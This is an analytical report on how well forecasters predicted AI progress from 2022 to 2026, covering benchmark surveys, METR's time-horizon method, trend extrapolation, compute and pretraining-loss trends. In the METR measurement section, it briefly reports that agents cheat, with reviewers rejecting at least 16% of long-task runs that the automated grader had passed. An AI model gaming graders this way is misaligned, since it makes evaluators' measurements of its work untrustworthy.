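*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored the personal forecasts Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. The June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second time. Their median forecast was 72.5%, at a time when Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

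To forecast progress on MATH, Steinhardt listed specific improvements that developers could make within a year, such as a larger model or better step-by-step reasoning, and guessed how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although the forecast was based on only some of them happening. The list also omitted the extra data that larger models usually train on.

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or another field, and the rest were superforecasters, a name that Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave to the most accurate 2% in an earlier geopolitical tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*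 gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
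| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the Brier score was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. One event forecast at 2.3% proves little by happening, since about one in 43 such events should. Four outcomes with an average forecast of 9.7% are harder to attribute to bad luck, but they weren't independent. All of them depended on better language models, so one wrong belief could have produced four misses. There was also a warning in 2022, when a reader of Steinhardt's first post noticed that Metaculus's expected date for an olympiad gold had hardly shifted after Minerva.

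General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses, because in the same tournament both the superforecasters and the experts were much too hopeful about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scores those 69 and cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions. The review found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who had lowered their forecasts in August 2021 to correct for this possible bias would have predicted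 results on the MATH benchmark even less accurately.

### A survey with a one-year window

The closest match for a twelve-month forecast is a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, which asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It drew 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Five questions asked respondents to predict the best score on a benchmark related to AI research.

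| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; a human expert scores about 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
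| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage-based tests, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change from the opening scores would have missed by 40. The median forecasts were far more accurate than in 2021, and some were too high and others too low.

SWE-Bench Verified was the benchmark where forecasters overestimated progress, as the best score reached only about 81%. Their reasoning was sensible. They expected bug-fixing to suit models trained to reason step by step, and noted that developers compete hard on this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they leave the lower part of the curve. Epoch AI found that at least one of the models it had run solved 87% of the problems, so faulty questions don't seem to explain the gap.

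The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many forecasters thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since doing so would bring scrutiny. Others noted that the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

The crowd forecast a top FrontierMath score of 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst argued that scores would clearly pass 50% and that 75% was a reasonable guess, and later blamed the miss partly on reading too much into o3. That judgment may be too harsh, because some of the problems were found in 2026 to be faulty. If the best model earned no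 credit on those, it solved 60% to 70% of the sound problems, and the crowd's forecast was right partly because of wrong answer keys. On the reported scores, though, the higher forecasts were wrong. A Metaculus question on whether scores would pass 85% before 2026 drew 293 forecasters and resolved No.

Other people who expected fast progress also overestimated it in 2025. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, included numerical predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on those quantities was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other respondents and scored slightly worse, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

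The survey also let people enter 80% ranges, which should contain the actual result four times in five. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it 81% of the time on average, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the nearly 700 ranges cover only five outcomes. One different model release in December would have made hundreds of correct ranges wrong at once.

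### Risk ratings and revenue

The second half of the survey asked about the world outside benchmarks, beginning with OpenAI's own risk ratings. Under a framework from 2023, OpenAI graded its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and 65% that model autonomy would rise from low to medium. All three rises happened. The Brier scores are:

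- cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12

The average Brier score across the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, and the weapons question accounts for most of the error. Without it the average would be 0.14. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But a model could also earn the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen.

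A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts of a company's own ratings depend partly on whether the company changes its rating system.

The survey's forecasters made their worst miss on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, up from $4.7 billion in the survey's background notes. The result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained it. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The result was about 0.6%.

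### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is now the steadiest source of new forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the general public. Most of the questions are still open, but several have been resolved early.

In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A reader commented under the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had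 solved five, while the previous best models had solved one each and three between them. Each extra solution therefore moves the score by almost seven points.

The same happened with time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in which panellists forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at 80% rather than 50% reliability. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

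Individual forecasters can be scored in more detail when they write down their reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to about 40, when the best measured model had a time horizon of just under five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a bit under 20 hours, and she added a few hours because the trend might recently have sped up.

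Seven weeks later she called that forecast much too low. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that agents would probably pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks left. In November, METR reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The two figures come from different task sets, and METR may not yet have measured the year's strongest model. So far, the January forecast, which extrapolated the trend, has held up better than the March revision, which relied on one striking release, as many FrontierMath forecasts had after o3.

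Cotra's January list also had five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage in 2026, at about 80% each, and five that it probably wouldn't, at about 20% each. In August, with help from two AI models, she judged where they stood in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | not yet |
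| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | not yet |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | A long text game or visual novel to rival the best | not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | arguable |

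Several AI systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 on the 2026 olympiad. Whether AI met the milestone for papers is debatable. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but critics doubted that they could write up the work well enough on their own. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. They implied about four successes in the first group and one in the second by New Year, and by mid-August there had been about three and perhaps one. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

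Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, were further off. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Sceptics on the panel pointed out that only one had been solved in 25 years and doubted that current systems could produce new ideas. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a handful of forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an independent, published solution by an AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

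The LEAP question may nevertheless resolve No for 2027, because it requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland cut his 2027 forecast to 2% after finding this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland's 2027 forecast will probably prove right under the question's wording, but it was a very poor guide to how soon AI would solve such a problem, and his 2030 forecast was a better one.

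Headline predictions are harder to learn from. *State of AI Report* has published a list of predictions every year since 2018 and graded each list a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a success rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses. Of the 18 predictions labelled research, 10 were hits. The predictions carry no probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether 48% is good. Half of the ten predictions from 2025 were partial hits, compared with 8 of the 59 earlier ones, which suggests that the 2025 predictions were worded too loosely.

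### Simple trends and crowds

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favoured such rules because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where personal judgment mostly adds error.

The no-change rule works less well for AI benchmarks, and would have missed by 40 points on the 2025 survey. MATH had almost no trend to extend in 2021, only a few early results below 15% before a single large jump. By the end of 2024, forecasters had years of benchmark histories, and Cotra could start from six years of time-horizon data. These longer histories are probably one reason one-year benchmark forecasts improved so much after 2021. The forecasters also changed, from Hypermind's professionals to people who follow AI closely, and each set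 of forecasts covered only four or five benchmarks, too few to separate the effect of longer histories from that of different forecasters.

Combining forecasts helps more reliably than picking a clever forecaster. The median forecast of the tournament's participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. An older analysis of all AI questions on Metaculus found that the crowd forecasts comfortably outperformed naive baselines.

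A little arithmetic shows where the gain comes from and where it stops. Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts: a shared bias *b* that everyone has, and a personal error with spread *s* that differs from one person to the next. The average squared error is then:

- for one forecaster: *b*² + *s*²
- for the average of *n* forecasters: *b*² + *s*²/*n*

If forecasters share a bias of 10 points and their individual errors have a spread of 20, a typical forecaster is off by about 22 points and the average of 100 forecasters by about 10. Adding another thousand barely helps, because the shared bias remains. Using the median gives much the same result. Forecasts of AI progress in 2022 had a shared bias, with nearly everyone too low, so averaging could not correct it.

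In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounted a disagreement about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Within a year, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test of forecasting real-world events.

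Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with human superforecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on Metaculus's own questions, professional forecasters were still ahead, while bots came close to the crowd's accuracy. In 2025, a reader had complained that the test favors humans, because it compares one model's single forecast with the median of many superforecasters, who benefit from averaging. None of these comparisons isolates questions about AI progress, the one subject on which human crowds have repeatedly shared a bias.

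### Why real-world effects stay hard

In the 2025 survey, the same forecasters, predicting one year ahead, made small errors on benchmarks and large ones on revenue, risk ratings and public concern. Epoch AI attributes the larger errors to forecasters having less reliable data to extrapolate from. That fits revenue, where the background figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With December's numbers, the starting point would have been about $6.4 billion.

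Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, so even with a correct baseline they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Better data would have closed roughly a fifth of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest came from expecting the usual growth rate in a year when growth was unusually fast.

Benchmarks are also easier to forecast because a percentage score can't pass 100%. This limits how much a forecaster can overestimate progress, and a forecast of 90% on a test that models are about to finish will usually be close. Revenue has no such limit, public concern can stay near zero however much the models improve, and a risk rating depends on a committee's decision. A capability forecast that has done well on benchmarks therefore covers only the first step toward a milestone that depends on customers, regulators or a company's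 own announcement. Cotra's range for combined revenue in December 2026 is $60 billion to $300 billion, and that fivefold spread seems about right after 2025.

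## What trends in compute and capability imply for the next year

The one-year forecasts that did best in 2025 and 2026 mostly extended a measured trend. To forecast a milestone this way, a forecaster needs the measure's current level, the level that counts as the milestone, and the growth rate. Forecasters usually use METR's time horizon, partly because its unit, hours of skilled human work, is meaningful outside the test.

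### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt each task, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program marks the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, counts 228 tasks in the version that METR used until May 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure.

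METR next fits a curve for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, α is the model's strength, and β is how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, where log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's estimates for public models in early 2026 of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%.

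A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

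*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That update, which is also the source of the 27-hour figure for the best public models, used new tasks with checkable answers, so the change of tasks may explain some of the apparent speed-up.

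Measurement has also become harder. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by May 2026 it had so few that it labelled every estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Agents also cheat, and on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automated grader had passed.

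Longer tasks fix the first problem, but a program can grade only some kinds of work, so METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

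### From a doubling time to a date

If a measure doubles at a steady pace, then:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The number of doublings left before a milestone is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the milestone to the starting point. Going from 27 hours to 160 hours, which is four 40-hour weeks, requires a 5.9-fold increase, or 2.57 doublings.

- At 3.6 months per doubling: 3.6 × 2.57 = 9.2 months
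- At 7 months per doubling: 7 × 2.57 = 18 months

The twelve-month deadline falls between the two estimates. The milestone requires 2.57 doublings, so it arrives in time if the doubling time averages less than 4.7 months over the coming year. Forecasters can sometimes choose a threshold that makes the forecast less dependent on the rate. An 80-hour horizon would arrive in 5.6 months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow one, so it looks likely within the year at either rate.

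For 160 hours, the forecaster needs a probability that the doubling time stays below 4.7 months. A simple way to get one is to assume that the doubling time is as likely to come out a given proportion above the estimate as below it, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The probability is then:

P = Φ(ln(12 ÷ M) ÷ σ)

M is the number of months from the first formula, here 9.2, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The result depends almost entirely on σ, the typical proportional error in the doubling time.

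METR's own error bars give the lowest estimate of σ for the doubling time, about 0.13. Its January estimate on the old tasks was a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with a 95% range from 129 to 211. But those error bars only reflect uncertainty about the past rate, and the rate itself changes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Assuming each time that the previous rate would hold would have led to errors of 12%, 27% and 19%, which gives a σ of about 0.23.

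| Assumption | Chance of 160 hours within twelve months |
|---|---|
| Only the statistical error in METR's fit (σ = 0.13) | 98% |
| Changes as large as those since 2024 (σ = 0.23) | 87% |
| Changes twice as large (σ = 0.46) | 72% |
| One chance in four of a return to seven months, otherwise σ = 0.23 | 66% |

The 98% estimate is far too confident. The other three are defensible, and the one-in-four weight in the last row is a guess. Three past changes, all in the same direction, are too few to estimate σ reliably, so about 75% seems right for the underlying capability.

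The probability is lower for a forecasting question that can only be settled by a published measurement. METR says that a measurement takes at least one or two weeks, and often much longer to reach publication. If publication took two months, the model would have to come out by month ten, and the probability would fall from 87% to 63%. Counting from the release date of the 27-hour model, as METR does when it plots its points, would recover some of that time. METR would also need enough tasks of around 160 hours to support the estimate, and nobody outside METR knows whether it will have them.

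The required reliability matters even more. If the 80% horizon is still one eighth of the 50% horizon, it is now about 3.4 hours, and 160 hours is 5.6 doublings away. Those doublings would take 20 months even at the fast rate, and the chance of reaching 160 hours within twelve months is between 1% and 13%, depending on the σ used.

### What the hours are worth

The starting level is less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people were timed on. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. A starting point of 12 hours would put the 160-hour milestone 13.6 months away, while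 a starting point of 62 hours would put it within five months. If next year's test has the same error, the two errors mostly cancel, but METR has just changed its tasks and may do so again, which could change the error.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of time horizon represent equal progress. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the growth since then was relatively easy. They don't dispute that the growth has been exponential, but their result gives some reason not to assume that going from 27 to 160 hours will take the same effort as earlier increases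 of the same proportion.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about automation. He objects that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them, few carry a penalty for mistakes, and none involve working with others. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire with no background on the project could do in two hours.

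There is now some evidence from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimated METR-style horizons with the success rates that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted the figure upward) and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

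OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check on that last claim. It reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. Still, this evidence supports Naam's claim about reliable work, although the 50% horizon has grown nearly as fast as on METR's tasks.

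A milestone like "an agent does a month's work at a company without help" is much further away than a 160-hour horizon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Chips

Compute grows more steadily than test scores do, so it is tempting to forecast from it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Two other measures have risen faster:

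- The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, again according to Epoch AI, which works out at 3.3-fold a year.
- Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Newer chips account for much of the rise, and Epoch AI expects it to slow.

Quarterly additions to compute roughly determine how much the whole industry can use for experiments, training and serving customers. The size of the largest single site limits how big a training run one developer can do in one place. Agent capacity affects how many agents can work at once and how long each can keep going, which matters for milestones that a developer can reach by using a lot of compute on one problem.

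None of these trends can be converted into a date for a named milestone. In 2023, new chip capacity doubled about 2.6 times, while the time horizon, on its long-run trend, doubled 1.7 times. At today's rates, new chip capacity doubles 1.3 times a year and the horizon 3.3 times. Each doubling of new chip capacity therefore went with about two thirds of a doubling in the horizon in 2023, and goes with about two and a half doublings now. Part of the difference is delay, because developers need months to install chips and train on them. But a ratio that nearly quadruples in three years is no use for predicting whether a model will pass 50% on a particular test by next December.

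Compute forecasts are useful for predicting milestones that concern compute itself, such as a training run of a given size. For other milestones, they are mainly useful for checking whether the conditions behind a capability trend still hold.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is closer to capability. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly, on average, a model in training predicts the next fragment of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and 0.76 means 2.1.

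*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives this number for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the slower rate, it would take nearly three years to reach even 0.70.

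Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear next. A forecaster can take the fall in loss as a reason to raise the odds on hard milestones in general, but it doesn't show which milestones are more likely, whether a proof, a computer virus or a better tax return.

Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, a 34-fold increase that a forecast based on loss alone would have missed.

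Comparing companies is even harder, because each measures loss on different text. Anthropic responded with its own curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he lists drawbacks to using it as an agreed limit on development.

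### When the trend breaks

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that nothing important will change during the forecast window. That assumption failed in late 2024, when OpenAI and then others released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success. Epoch AI tested whether four measures of capability changed pace around that time and found that three sped up. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

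OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. At the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, the formula would have predicted a 12-hour horizon in November 2026. METR estimated in February 2026, nine months earlier, that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. At Greenblatt's rate for 2025, 135 days per doubling, the formula would have predicted April 2026, only two months late.

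But a growth rate can be based on data that is too recent. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3 with a time horizon only a quarter longer, so a line through those two models would have given a doubling time of almost a year. Forecasters can also expect breaks from the trend that don't happen. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that heavy spending on reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours. A window of a year or two with at least six models is a reasonable compromise.

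One break in the trend does limited damage to a twelve-month forecast. If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half midway through the year, the final level is 1.8 times what the old trend predicted. That error matters mainly for thresholds near the predicted level. METR used a shorter period in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extending the horizon trend aggressively for six months to judge the risk from further development. It added that it couldn't rule out a break from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

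Whether the acceleration of 2026 will last is harder to judge. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index's frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but only because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and caught up. On this account, reinforcement learning at scale sped up each company's progress only once. A forecaster who accepts this explanation would project the present rate forward without adding further acceleration.

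METR's study of Anthropic suggests the opposite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and by October 2026 it attributed most of the gain to AI's help with research. If that is right, the gain could keep growing.

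The loss data are disputed in a similar way. OpenAI credits its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-running research and compute investments, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of saved-up research and idle computing capacity at once, a backlog that would run out. The curve may also have bent only because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an explanation thezvi doubts but doesn't exclude.

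gw's explanation fits the timing well, and it would make the slope of 0.156 a year a poor guide to late 2027. It says less about the first half of 2027, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the backlog is left.

### The case for a slowdown

Growth this fast needs money, electricity and chips, and all three have limits. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors. In January, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, Epoch AI estimated that they needed tens of gigawatts, comparable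 to what New York State uses.

Growth in chip sales has fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further decline, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and notes that Nvidia was between two generations of chips.

Training methods may also run into a limit. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's compute, the developer could increase it tenfold without buying more chips. Once it uses half, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. If this reallocation produced much of the recent speed-up in time horizons, the doubling time should lengthen towards its earlier value.

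Twelve months is probably too short for most of these constraints to have much effect. If quarterly chip sales stopped growing now and stayed flat for a year, the installed total would still grow about 1.9-fold, compared with 2.5-fold if sales kept growing, because after steady growth of 2.5-fold a year, current sales are large relative to everything sold earlier. Developers also get more from the chips they have. Power shortages could limit growth sooner, because chips can't run without electricity, and worldwide averages don't show how close any one developer is to that limit.

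Capability growth would have to slow early to delay the milestone beyond twelve months. If the horizon's growth rate halved six months from now, the horizon would pass 160 hours after 12.5 months instead of 9.2. If the rate halved in the eighth month, it would still pass 160 hours within the year.

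## How soon a second leading lab follows the first

A trend in the best score gives an estimate of when the first developer will pass a threshold. Forecasting whether a second leading lab will pass it within the same twelve months also requires an estimate of the lag between the two labs, which the trend doesn't provide. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta can all buy the best American chips, so the lags among them show how fast rivals catch up when export controls don't restrict them.

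### Pioneers in other industries

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the early studies and traced first-mover advantage to three sources. A pioneer can stay ahead technically by learning from experience or winning a patent race, it can take scarce assets before anyone else wants them, and its customers may find it costly to switch. Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until the technology and the market are less uncertain, enter when the technology changes direction, and profit from the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

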